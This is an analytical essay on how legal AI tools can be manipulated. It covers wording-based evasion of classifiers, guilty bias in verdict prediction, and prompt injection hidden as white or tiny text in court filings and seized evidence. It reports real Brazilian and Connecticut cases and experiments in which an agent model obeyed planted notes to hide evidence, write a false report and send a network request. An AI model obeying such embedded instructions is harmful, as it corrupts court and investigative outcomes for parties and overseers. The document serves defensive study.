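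An attacker can also use the training data to choose which words to add, without access to the model. Xu and colleagues took the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in their training set and inserted them into unfair ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to about 60%. They present this as a danger if training data leaks, but when a court trains a model on its published judgments, the data is already public.

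Even this may be more effort than necessary. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network security, argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. A lawyer could do the equivalent by copying the vocabulary of petitions that got a quick hearing, perhaps without knowing that a model was involved. The accuracy figures from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a poor estimate of what litigants could achieve, because they measure a kind of attacker that courts are unlikely to meet.

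### What models learn from published judgments

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much a legal model can learn from stock phrases. The researchers trained models to predict whether claims in the UK Employment Tribunal won, lost or ended in some other way. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions and gave the models a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The summaries came from judgments written after the tribunal had decided each case, so their wording could reveal the result. Shortcut learning is when a model relies on such cues instead of the facts that ought to decide the case.

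The researchers' best model used 5,000 three-word phrases. An LLM picked out 200 of them (4%) that stated or hinted at the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model or comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 giveaway phrases alone | 56.07 |
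| Trained on all phrases, giveaways removed for the test | 60.85 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 61.62 |
| Legal experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

The giveaway wording alone was enough to beat the experts, but removing it before training lowered the model's score by less than a point, so other wording was evidently useful too.

This study involved no attack, but its result suggests an easy form of evasion. If a court trained a model on judgments and then used it on filings, the model could give weight to phrases that only judges had written in the training data. An employer could then fill its response with "the claimant failed to" while keeping to a normal legal style. As a precaution, the court could remove these giveaway phrases before training, but they are harder to identify. In a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor and a doctoral candidate agreed on 73%, and the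 LLM agreed with the professor on only 53%.

### When one word changes liability

Whether a reworded document counts as evasion depends on whether a reader would treat it as equivalent to the original, and researchers often treat texts as equivalent when a lawyer would not. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports an attack that cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, using about 218 queries per text. The paper describes one of the changes, from "Congress" to "Senate", as subtle. That is fair for a model that sorts news by topic, since the article is still about politics, but in a dispute over whether a bill became law, the same change could reverse the answer.

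*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate how well a change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting only changes that average at least 4. Human judgment is better than an automatic similarity score, but it depends on who is asked. Ordinary readers may see little difference between "he knew the goods were stolen" and "he should have known the goods were stolen", even though only the first man is guilty under a law that requires actual knowledge.

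Whether two versions of a legal document have the "same meaning" therefore depends on the question being asked. Thousands of rewordings are equivalent for a tool that decides which unit handles a case, but far fewer are equivalent for one that predicts liability. A practical test of equivalence is whether competent lawyers who have not seen the model's answer would give both versions the same label. They would label the former partner's request routine whether it said "lapsed" or "been cut off", so using "cut off" to change the urgency classifier's answer is evasion. In the custody dispute, however, the same edit adds a factual claim, because "cut off" hints that the woman stopped the visits, which could count against her when the court decides about custody.

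The benchmark in *Which Changes Matter?*, from May 2026, scores models on relevant and irrelevant changes. A model's invariance is the share of irrelevant changes that leave its output the same. The study also introduces LexGuard, a system that translates statutes into logical conditions. One LLM agent extracts facts and statutes for the prosecution, and another does so for the defence. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then rejects any statute whose conditions the facts do not meet.

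LexGuard, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had an invariance to irrelevant changes of 26%, compared with only 6% for GPT-5.2 alone. It was also better at naming the statutes that applied after a relevant change, scoring 0.81 against 0.72. But the attacks still turned 50% of LexGuard's initially correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2 alone. These success rates are based on very few cases, because the systems rarely named exactly the right set of statutes before the attacks. LexGuard's detailed results imply only two to four initially correct cases for each type of attack in each dataset. The irrelevant changes were also hostile additions, not paraphrases. Checking an LLM's answer against formal conditions is promising, but this test is weak evidence that it would stop subtle rewording.

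### Models that accept the prosecution's account

If a model relies on the account of whoever wrote the facts, the writer can influence its label without substituting synonyms. Jeong and Lee (September 2026) studied this problem in criminal cases in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. The fact descriptions in criminal judgments largely follow the prosecution's account, even when the court acquits. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals, and asked models for a verdict based on the facts. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, labeled 84.49% of the acquitted defendants guilty, a tendency Jeong and Lee call guilty bias.

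Their remedy, OBJECTION, makes the same model play judge and defence lawyer. The judge decides in turn whether the act fits the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. After each provisional answer, the lawyer argues for the defendant and the judge decides again. The process ends as soon as one answer leads to an acquittal. The lawyer's partisanship seems to be essential, because on a separate set of cases OBJECTION wrongly convicted 23.2% of innocent defendants, and 56.4% when a neutral critic replaced the lawyer.

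The paper's headline result is a drop in the false guilty rate, the share of innocent defendants the model labels guilty, from 82.93% to 16.69%. The 82.93% comes from a different model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on artificial acquittals. The table instead compares each model with and without the lawyer.

| Model | False guilty rate, before → after | Guilty defendants acquitted, before → after |
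|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% → 16.69% | 9.99% → 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% → 29.89% | 1.16% → 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% → 46.39% | 45.08% → 19.05% |

For Qwen, this means 1,438 fewer wrongful convictions and 275 more wrongful acquittals, which is a good trade-off if one takes the presumption of innocence seriously. But Llama convicted more innocent people with the lawyer than without, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini barely improved, from 59.71% to 58.46%. These are small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

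A model's false guilty rate may fall because it acquits more often, even if it hasn't begun to base its verdicts on the evidence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, tested for this in November with 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. The two versions in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so the charge holds in one and fails in the other. With OBJECTION, the newer Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted only 10% of the failed charges, but it also rejected 39% of the valid ones.

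Ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs gave almost perfect results on new pairs. But when the researchers tested the fine-tuned models on cases that lacked decisive evidence, some containing only the accusation, the models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of them. Wang and colleagues' method edits a model's weights to change unsupported verdicts while preserving supported ones. With Qwen3-8B, it kept both error rates on the pairs below 9%, but it was still wrong in almost half of the cases with insufficient evidence.

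A prosecutor who writes an honest account of the allegations benefits from this weakness without trying to, and a dishonest party can exploit it by stating a disputed point as settled fact. Adversarial training on synonyms would not help, because the model's error does not come from unusual wording. A court could give the model both sides' accounts, but that may not be enough. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), LLMs acting as jurors kept the same view in about 70% to 80% of cases after receiving the defendant's statement. Sometimes the statement hurt the defendant, because a juror treated remorse as an admission.

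LLMs seem to resist open appeals to sympathy. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes experiments that varied how sympathetic a defendant was and how strongly precedent supported each result. The LLMs followed the legal rules more closely than human judges did. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight LLMs decisions with fixed rules, such as a mortgage application from someone whose credit score was slightly too low. A vivid story of hardship had almost no effect on the decisions, but the models usually responded when a relevant fact changed.

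Emotive adjectives may therefore be a smaller worry with LLMs than the previous results suggest, at least where the rules are clear. It is less clear whether this applies to urgency, because Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain nothing relevant to the decision, whereas in a request for protection a description of fear is part of the evidence. The models resisted the stories, but seven of the eight reversed their decisions when the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve the application regardless.

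## Instructions hidden in court filings

In Chun and Elkins's experiment, a direct instruction changed decisions that a story of hardship did not change. Developers train LLMs to follow instructions, but LLMs cannot reliably identify who wrote them. Someone can therefore put an instruction in a court document and hope that the court's LLM, or the other side's, will follow it. By November 2026, Brazilian courts had found 83 attempts at such prompt injection, and a Connecticut court had punished another attempt.

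### One stream of text

Developers call the court's standing instruction to an LLM a system prompt. The model receives it and the filing as one sequence of tokens. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formula for models that assess texts in this way. (The "judge" in their title is an LLM that grades something, not a judge in a court.)

R = P(X, C)

Here P is the model, X is the text to assess, C is the context, which includes the instructions and criteria, and R is the result, such as a label or a score. The formula separates X and C, but the model receives them as one text and has to distinguish them by wording, position and formatting. Prompt injection succeeds when a sentence in X affects R as if it were part of C.

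Developers try to mark the boundary between the operator's instructions and the document by putting special tokens around the instructions. They also train the model to give those instructions more weight than anything in a document. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the document but can't rule it out, because the priority is learned and no separate mechanism enforces it.

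An article on Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, compares these hidden instructions to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. This fix isn't available for an LLM, because it takes in everything as text to continue.

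### How white text reaches the model

Suppose that in the protection-order case the former partner's reply is a PDF with a sentence in white letters under the last paragraph. The sentence tells any AI to leave the hospital letter out of its summary. The file then goes through five steps:

1. **Upload.** The court stores the PDF. The file consists largely of drawing instructions, which give the characters, font, size, colour and position of each piece of text.
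2. **Display.** A clerk opens the file, and a viewer program follows the drawing instructions. It draws white letters on a white page, so the clerk sees a blank space.
3. **Extraction.** The summariser needs plain text, so another program copies the characters out of the file. It normally drops their colour and size, and often their position. The white sentence now looks the same as the paragraphs around it.
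4. **Assembly.** The court's software puts the extracted text after its own instruction, together with the woman's documents.
5. **Generation.** The LLM processes the whole sequence and writes the summary.

Invisible text becomes ordinary input at the third step. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) call this flattening in *CrackedPDFs* and point out that it can destroy the evidence that a person never saw the text. A guard (a separate model or rule that screens documents for prompt injection) may still flag the wording as suspicious. But if it runs after extraction, it cannot detect that the letters were white.

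Anyone can repeat the third step by hand. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, recommends copying all the text from a PDF into a plain text editor, where white letters turn black. He writes that the great majority of Brazilian court systems extract text directly. In 2023, CNJ's national repository, Codex, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text. Sagin argues that a later audit of Codex would easily find hidden instructions. An audit could find sentences that address an AI, but plain text does not record which words were white, so hidden text that reads like normal argument would be much harder to identify.

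With some tools, a person has even less chance of noticing hidden instructions. LexIA, which the Mato Grosso state court launched in 2025, can automatically load a whole case file into an LLM. Sagin writes that human review and audit logs were LexIA's main protection as of May 2026, and that its public documentation describes no filter that separates visible from invisible text.

A scanned page is a picture, so the software uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it into text. OCR misses white letters, just as a person does. But if a PDF already contains text, most systems extract it without using OCR.

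Attackers can use several kinds of hiding place:

- **Invisible text** includes letters in the background colour, letters too small to notice, text beyond the edge of the page or under an image, and characters with no width.
- **Metadata** includes file properties and comments, which people rarely open.
- **Text read from images** includes small or faint writing in a picture, which OCR may pick up even if a reader overlooks it.

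CIJMG, the Minas Gerais advisory centre, also warns that instructions can be hidden in visible places that few people check, such as captions, bibliographies and the ends of long documents. A hiding place works only if the court's software reads it. For example, a program that ignores metadata blocks instructions hidden there, even if ignoring metadata wasn't intended as a defence.

### Giving an order or shifting a score

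The urgency classifier only scores wording, so the same white sentence could not act as an instruction to it. At most, the sentence would shift the score, which would be evasion by adding words. To do this well, an attacker has to know or guess which wording the model associates with each label, and that wording may differ for another court's model.

Prompt injection requires no such knowledge. The attacker writes the desired result in plain language, and the same sentence can work on different LLMs and for different tasks. But anyone who finds the sentence immediately understands its purpose, while a carefully chosen adjective looks like normal advocacy.

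The possible damage depends on what the LLM produces. If the LLM is used as a classifier and the software accepts only labels from a fixed list, an attacker can at most choose which of those labels a file gets. If a file is wrongly labeled "urgent", the judge who receives it may soon notice the mistake.

A summary gives the attacker more options. One of CIJMG's examples is an instruction to omit the other side's arguments and give the case top urgency. An omission is hard to spot because the judge uses the summary to avoid rereading the whole file. In the protection-order case, the judge might never learn that the hospital letter existed.

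When an AI system drafts a decision, an attacker can try to influence the decision itself. A petition in São Paulo contained instructions in white text for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and any urgent relief requested, and to summon the defendant. A judge still has to sign such a draft, but would start from a text that already gives one party what it wants.

### The fine in Parauapebas

Sagin calls the Parauapebas judgment the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. On 12 May 2026, the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, decided a worker's R$842,500.87 claim for recognition as an employee, severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. The defendant never responded, and the court granted part of the claim.

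The worker's petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other command they received. The judge revealed the instruction by changing the colour of the text. He fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), and reported them to the Pará bar and the regional labour court's oversight office. He held that the wrong was complete once the lawyers filed the document, even though the instruction had achieved nothing.

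The lawyers said publicly that they disagreed with the fine and had wanted to "protect the client from AI itself" (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). Tavares, writing four weeks after the judgment, mentions no appeal.

The lawyers' explanation fits the wording of the hidden sentence better than the headlines do. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes an attempt to influence the court's tool, but in Brazilian procedure the defendant, not the court, contests a petition. The sentence would have been most useful against a defence lawyer who pasted the petition into a chatbot and asked for a reply. This does not excuse the lawyers, since the defendant would have received a deliberately weak defence without knowing why. Sagin thinks the sentence could also have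 distorted a draft decision if the court had used an LLM to write one.

Accounts also differ on how the court found the text. Tom's Hardware credits the court's AI, which Marques, in *Prompt injection*, identifies as Galileu, a generative tool that all Brazilian labour courts use to help draft rulings. Sagin, who quotes the judgment at length, says that the court noticed irregularities while analysing the document, and that the judgment mentions Galileu. Both accounts could be true if Galileu's output made the judge look more closely.

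The difference matters because the case is sometimes treated as proof that court AI can resist manipulation. If Galileu did flag the sentence, it detected one very obvious attempt, written in capital letters and addressed to artificial intelligence by name, and it might still miss a less conspicuous instruction.

### Other cases in Brazil

More cases came to light within weeks. The São Paulo petition, part of a lawsuit against a bank, dated from 2025, but the court did not notice its white text until May 2026. On 19 May, the judge ordered the lawyer to explain the text. The court told Tavares that it had found the text through "adequate and supervised" use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said it was investigating and that many people work on its petitions.

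In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a law firm defending Banco BMG found an instruction hidden in a 20-page appeal for a chatbot to make any summary favour the claimant over the bank. On 29 May, the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. In June, a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

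Lawyers' organisations also began to respond. *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, 2026), submitted to Brazil's national institute of lawyers on 25 May, proposed a formal opinion on the practice. The opinion would also cover the courts' conduct, including how openly they disclose their use of AI and how they preserve hidden text as evidence.

Brazil's Supreme Court detected its first case of hidden instructions in September. A tool that the court's technology staff had built to find malicious interference flagged a petition, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer represented a public employee whose appointment under a racial quota had been annulled by the Minas Gerais courts. The lawyer took responsibility for the hidden text and said that his client knew nothing about it. Macia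 reports that by 25 September, two justices had voted to fine him R$3,242.

This text was unusual because it consisted mostly of arguments rather than commands. Macia found two identical hidden passages under a heading about strong arguments for granting the appeal. In more than 400 words, the text set out the client's case and suggested the outcome. A filter designed to detect commands could miss such a passage. An LLM asked to list the appellant's best points might use it without following any command, and the other side would have no chance to answer arguments it could not see.

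The second Supreme Court case was much cruder. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reported on 1 October that the lawyer of a defendant over the acts of 8 January was fined R$5,000 for tiny text at the top of a petition. RedeTV! reports that the text was an instruction to the AI to refuse all commands from "GPT". It is hard to see how this would have helped the client, since a person would handle the file if the AI refused to. The lawyer said he had not known about the text, and he appealed.

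He may be telling the truth. Sagin notes that some law firms keep reminders for their staff in white text in their templates, and these end up in the PDF unless somebody removes them. An office reminder is unlikely to contain an order to an AI, but a colleague could have put such an order in a shared template. Finding hidden text therefore doesn't always show who wrote it, even if a lawyer signed the document.

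The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has made the most systematic search so far. On 20 May, it opened an internal inquiry into suspected prompt injection attempts by lawyers and law firms. On 12 August, the court's technology commission took note of CNJ's recommendations on prompt injection and heard that machines bought for AI work were already being used to analyse it, according to the minutes, STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026).

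*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. One petition, from a murder case, contained a command for any AI to interpret the document in a way that accepted the defence's arguments. That case went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar. Luis Felipe Salomão, an STJ judge, told Bonin that all the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud. The court can catch some attempts, but the count of 40 filings doesn't show what share of attempts its barriers stop.

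### Elliott's filings in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. On 24 July 2026, he asked the court to hold the company in default, which can let a claimant win without a full contest. The chief clerk had refused an earlier request. The new motion contained instructions, in tiny white 3-point type, for any AI reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

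The instructions appeared under the heading and again at the end. Judge Spader thought that Elliott had repeated them so that a model would process them several times, according to extracts in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). After unusual white space revealed the text, the judge ordered Elliott to explain why he should not be punished.

Elliott's next filing contained more white text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting in which he hoped nobody could see it and the other with a hidden link to a video. Spader wrote a 14-page decision and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically.

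The penalty also works as a technical defence, because Elliott can continue the case on paper, and printing removes metadata and text outside the page. White text does not print, so a scan of the page will not contain it either. Faint or very small text could survive, but a person could also see it.

Spader did not blame AI for what happened. Koebler quotes him as saying that AI tools, used honestly, can help people who cannot afford a lawyer give the court a readable document. He compared Elliott's hidden text to sending an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial.

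### The attempts nobody has found

The count of 83 Brazilian cases comes from the television programme *Fantástico*, which broadcast it on 1 November. It covers state courts, STJ and the Supreme Court, so it may include some of the 40 filings that STJ reported ten days later. Neither figure measures the share of all filings that contain hidden instructions.

STJ's 40 filings don't give a reliable rate. The court received 508,666 cases in 2025, or about 12,700 for each of the 40 filings, but a case can contain many filings, the 40 may come from more than one year, and a fair rate would count only the filings that somebody had checked. Known cases may have risen between May and November because lawyers copied a trick they read about in the news, or because courts started looking for it. The São Paulo petition went unnoticed for months when nobody was looking for hidden instructions.

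Most of the known attempts are also crude, perhaps because crude attempts are easier to find. White text can leave a suspicious gap on the page, though instructions in metadata do not, and it becomes visible as soon as somebody copies the document into another program. Subtler or better hidden instructions would be less likely to appear in these reports.

None of these cases shows an AI following a hidden instruction and changing a result. Spader's court did not use AI to review filings, the defendant in Parauapebas never filed a defence, and Cristiano Zanin, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the first case there, said he does not use AI for his analysis. A successful attack might produce a normal-looking summary and give nobody a reason to inspect the file. The cases are therefore good evidence that lawyers and litigants try prompt injection, but they give little indication of how often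 it succeeds.

A court could estimate what share of filings contain hidden instructions by checking a random sample of old filings in their original format. The estimate would still be a minimum, because the check would miss some kinds of hidden text, but it would be based on a known number of filings.

### Whether models obey

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested hidden instructions on questions so easy that a wrong answer was unlikely to be an ordinary error. One PDF contained a multiple-choice question on the sum of 1 and 2, with four options and C as the correct answer. At the top, the researchers added an instruction, in white or black text, telling LLMs to skip the question and give a particular answer. They compared both versions with a file that had no instruction.

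In five versions of the file, the instruction told the model to give a wrong answer, and in two of those the answer was a letter that was not among the options. The table shows how many times each model gave the wrong answer it was told to give.

| Model | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
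| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Instructions in white text reliably misled only GPT-4o, while those in black text misled four of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed neither on this question but followed the black text on a true-or-false question. A court that checks only for hidden text would therefore miss instructions in black text, which some models are more likely to follow.

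The difference between white and black text is surprising, because extracting text from a file removes its colour. If every system had simply extracted the text, both versions should have had the same effect, as they did with GPT-4o. The other systems may have processed the page as an image or filtered the file first, but Guo and colleagues did not investigate this. When they gave the models screenshots of two files, no model could read the white text. Two tools that use the same LLM could react differently to the same petition if different software prepares the file, so a court needs to test the whole tool with real PDFs, not just the model.

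The researchers also added a sentence to their own request, telling the model to ignore instructions in the PDF that led to wrong answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then answered correctly every time in the single-question tests. This is encouraging, but a sum has one right answer, which the model can produce on its own. The added sentence may help less with a judge's summary, which can leave out a document and still look acceptable.

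The experiment was small and has at least one odd result. In a file with two questions, DeepSeek-V3 is recorded as answering "Z", which was not an option, even when the file contained no instruction. Either someone recorded the answer wrongly or an earlier test influenced a later one. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and Sagin writes that newer models resist simple instructions better, though none is immune. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models exposed the trick and others did not.

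Research on LLMs as graders is closer to how courts use them. In their April 2026 review, Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 works from 863. One of these, from 2024, describes a prompt injection that makes a grader choose the attacker's answer over competing ones. A court tool that compares two parties' arguments would face a similar risk. Al Masoud and colleagues also note that some graders choose differently when the same answers are reordered, which could favour one party without any attack.

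The review is a better guide to the kinds of attack than to how well they work on current models. It covers defences and other uses of LLM graders as well as attacks. It accepted unpublished papers only if an author had more than 5,000 citations, so it probably missed some of the newest work.

### What extraction throws away

Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested whether software can recognise hidden instructions before or after extraction. Their benchmark, CrackedPDFs, came out in July 2026 and contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents. Of these, 9,774 contain hidden instructions and 19,548 are harmless. The researchers hid the text in several ways, including white letters, tiny letters and positions outside the page. The instructions ranged from steering a summary to extracting data.

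Some harmless files were matched controls, made from the same base document as a file with an instruction. Without them, a detector might learn to recognise traces of the program that made the files. All versions of a base document went into the same set, either training or test. The test set had 973 files with instructions and 1,946 without. A perfect F1 score here is 1.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
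|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made guard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | PDF structure and extracted text | 0.960 |

PromptGuard found only 25% of the files with instructions. The hybrid detector found 971 of the 973 and raised 78 false alarms (a false positive rate of 4%). It gave every file with an instruction a higher score than its matched control.

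These results support Thienpreecha and Subramanian's advice to inspect a PDF before flattening it, but the comparison with PromptGuard exaggerates the benefit. The researchers trained the hybrid detector on files from the same generator as the test files, an advantage PromptGuard did not have. The two detectors that used only structure also had this advantage and still performed poorly, so the text must have contributed a lot. The benchmark does not include a detector trained on the same cleaned text without the structure, so it does not show how much the structure adds.

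Another text-only model got a perfect score because it had learned to detect marker words that the researchers' software had put around the hidden instructions. The researchers did not count this score as a success, and they removed the markers before training the hybrid detector.

CrackedPDFs contains no court filings. Its harmless documents are artificial one-page handouts, memos, forms and invoices, while a real case file may have hundreds of pages, poor scans and old hidden text that nobody meant as an attack. The benchmark also measures only detection, not whether an LLM would have followed the instructions.

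The hybrid detector did worse on some hiding methods that the researchers had kept out of its training. With acrostics, where certain letters of the text spell out a message, it ranked the file with the instruction above its matched control only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In its note, CIJMG already warns judges about messages spelled out by the first letters of paragraphs.

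## Seized evidence and disclosed documents written by the other side

A judge who finds hidden white text in a petition knows which lawyer signed it and can demand an explanation. Investigators searching a seized phone and lawyers searching an opponent's email archive have a harder job. The other side may have written most of the material, over many years, and personal notes on a phone are unsigned. Investigators also can't refuse to read a suspicious file, because it may be the evidence they are looking for.

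Suppose the police in the protection-order case open a criminal investigation and seize the former partner's phone. It holds years of messages, and he wrote about half of them. The rest come from the woman, their son, his colleagues and a sister who once wrote to him about her illness. Most of these people have no part in the case, but a model that searches the phone processes everything they wrote. A wrong label could hide a threat he sent, or show the sister's diagnosis to an investigator who had no reason to see it.

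### One file, three readers

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for investigators who use LLMs. The attacker is the suspect, an accomplice, or someone who wants to frame or clear the suspect. Attackers have long tried to hide evidence, fabricate it, blame the wrong person or discredit the forensic software. With LLMs, they can now also try to make the investigators' own computer take actions after the seizure, such as alerting the suspect.

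The possible damage depends partly on the model's role. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four, in order of increasing autonomy:

1. The model translates an investigator's questions into commands for existing forensic tools.
2. It sorts and summarises large amounts of material, such as chat logs.
3. It interprets the content, for example by reconstructing a timeline.
4. It works as an agent that plans and carries out an analysis in many steps, with little supervision.

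The damage an attacker can do also depends on the model's permissions. If the model can only read, the attacker can at most corrupt its conclusions, but if it can also write files or use the network, planted text can change things outside the case file.

Attackers have one of three levels of knowledge. Some know only that an investigation might happen. Others know what type of tool the investigators use or what role the model has. The best informed know the product, the model, its instructions and the workflow. This level is easier to reach than it sounds, because a commercial forensic product comes with the same instructions for every customer. A suspect who guesses the product correctly can practise on a copy, although an attack prepared for one version may fail on the next.

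An attacker can manipulate the analysis in four ways: planting material in the evidence, bribing or deceiving the examiner, exploiting a flaw in the forensic tools, or corrupting the model's training. Breitinger and colleagues study only the first, because a typical suspect controls the contents of a phone until the police take it but has no access to the model's training data.

Three kinds of reader then process the evidence: fixed tools that extract text and other data, the human examiner, and the model. They can receive different content from the same file, which Breitinger and colleagues call a perception gap. The table gives some of their examples, assuming that the tools extract text and metadata without OCR, the examiner looks at documents as displayed, and the model accepts only text. "Hidden" means that the reader would miss the content in routine work, and "unreachable" means that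 the reader cannot process it at all.

| Planted content | Fixed tools | Human examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text in a PDF | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Metadata of a photograph | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the tools pass it on as text |
| Clear text inside a picture | Unreachable | Visible | Unreachable |

White text and metadata are the most useful places for an instruction, because the model can act on words that the examiner has not seen. This model cannot read text inside pictures, so it would miss any threats the former partner kept only as screenshots, though anyone scrolling through his photographs could read them. Adding OCR would change the table, so investigators have to work out the gaps in their own set-up.

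### Three planted notes

Breitinger and colleagues tested three attacks on disk images filled with invented evidence. They loaded the images into Autopsy, a widely used forensic program, and connected it through 18 read-only tools to Gemma-4-12b, a small open model working as an agent. Each attack used notes in plain text files, with nothing hidden.

In the first test, the disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses, which stood in for incriminating pictures. A note made to look like the output of picture-recognition software identified a different animal and included an instruction to change the label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs themselves because the connection delivered every file as text.

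In the second test, the examiner also gave the model a tool for writing files. The planted notes contained an instruction to record that the disk was badly corrupted and its data unreliable. The instruction didn't specify where to save this record, since a suspect could not know how the examiner's computer was organised. The model searched for a folder it could write to and saved the false report there.

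In the third test, the model had network access, and a note presented a web request as a compulsory step in the review. The model sent the request, which in a real case could alert a suspect that someone was examining the device. The possibility of an attack had already appeared in the model's reasoning text, so a safeguard that depends on the model recognising an attack would have failed.

These results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they work. Each comes from a single run on one small model, although in wider testing each attack also succeeded on at least two other models. The notes misled larger models less often. Many attempts failed because the model never opened the note. The attack therefore works best on a model capable enough to find the note but not to recognise it as a trick. Breitinger and colleagues did not test the large commercial models that a police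 force might buy. In the first test, the answer also mentioned the note, so a careful examiner could have opened the photographs and seen the mistake.

They propose several safeguards. The most direct is to let the model see the pictures. With that change, Gemma-4-12b reported that the note contradicted the photographs, but the fix worked for only one of the two models they tried. They didn't test the other safeguards systematically:

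- **Limited permissions** would confine the model to one case folder and stop it from overwriting files.
- **Network isolation** would block the third attack completely.
- **Marking** would wrap everything from the evidence in a label saying that it is untrusted material.
- **A trial run** with a harmless test instruction would show, before the real analysis, whether planted text can steer the set-up.

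Limiting the model's permissions protects the computer, but the model's conclusions can still be manipulated, since the first attack needed only read access. The protection also depends on the examiner, because the program that ran the model required approval for each action by default but let the user allow everything with a single click. An examiner who has approved fifty harmless requests may well use that option.

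### False claims and hidden orders

Planted text can make a claim or give an instruction. Suppose the former partner puts a backdated note on his phone saying that his brother had the phone on the weekend of the second assault. That claim could mislead a detective as easily as a model, because both might treat the note as an honest record. If he instead wrote a note telling any AI to skip that weekend's messages, a detective would find it strange, but a model might follow the instruction.

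Some sentences can be read as either a claim or an instruction. A person who reads that somebody has already checked a file and found it irrelevant will treat this as a claim, and may want to know who checked it. An LLM may respond as if told to ignore the file. The note in the rhinoceros test contained both a false claim and an instruction, so the result does not show which one changed the answer.

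DataSentinel, a detector that Breitinger and colleagues discuss, gives a model a test instruction together with the suspicious text and raises an alarm if the text makes the model abandon that instruction. The note about the brother would not interfere with the test, so DataSentinel would not flag it. A filter that looks for commands would also miss it. A false alibi is worded like a true one, and software cannot establish from the wording alone who had the phone.

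Investigators can check a false claim as they did before AI, by comparing it with evidence that the suspect didn't control. Phone company records might place the phone at the former partner's workplace that weekend. A model could help, for instance by detecting that the coordinates stored in a photograph don't match the scene it shows. But it has to receive both pieces of evidence and report the conflict instead of choosing one version.

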